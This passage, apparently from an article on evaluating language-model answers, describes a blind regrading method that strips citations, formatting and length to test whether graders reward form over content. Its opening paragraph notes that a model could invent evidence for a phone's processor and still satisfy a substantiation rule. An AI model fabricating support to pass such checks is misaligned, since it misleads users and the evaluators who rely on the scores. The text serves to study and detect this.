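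The benchmark's description of a smartphone mentions its display, cameras and battery but no processor. A model that followed the example for this phone would invent its evidence, but the sentence would still satisfy the substantiation rule. A separate rule requires product features to be accurate and might expose the invented detail, but the substantiation score alone shows only that the text contains reasons.

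### Grading with the form removed

A developer can test whether graders are rewarding form by having them compare the same pairs of answers three times. The first time, they see the answers as the model wrote them. The second time, they see copies without citations, headings, journal names or phrases like "research shows". The third time, the copies are also about the same length.

Suppose graders prefer the answers to the prompt that demands evidence in 68% of the original pairs, 57% after citations and formatting are removed, and 51% after the answers are also made equal in length. The final result is close to an even split, so the graders saw little difference in content. If the preference had stayed near 68%, the likely explanation would be that the demand improved the content.

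A model can prepare the copies, but someone has to check that it didn't drop a claim, correct an error or remove a qualifier. Shortening every long answer can also remove useful facts, which would hide a real improvement. To avoid this, evaluators can turn both answers into plain lists of claims, keep only those needed to answer the question, and judge each one separately. Asking for shorter answers in the original prompt would be a poor substitute because instructions to be brief made many models less accurate in the Phare tests.

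Graders can't judge grounding when the citations are removed, so they should score support separately, using the full answers. The blind comparison tests only whether the content improved. In the dental experiment, it might have shown whether the small difference in perceived factuality came from the content.

No published study appears to have regraded answers to prompts that demand evidence in this way. The closest example is the arena test that hid Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations, but that test varied the model's access to search, not the wording of the prompt.
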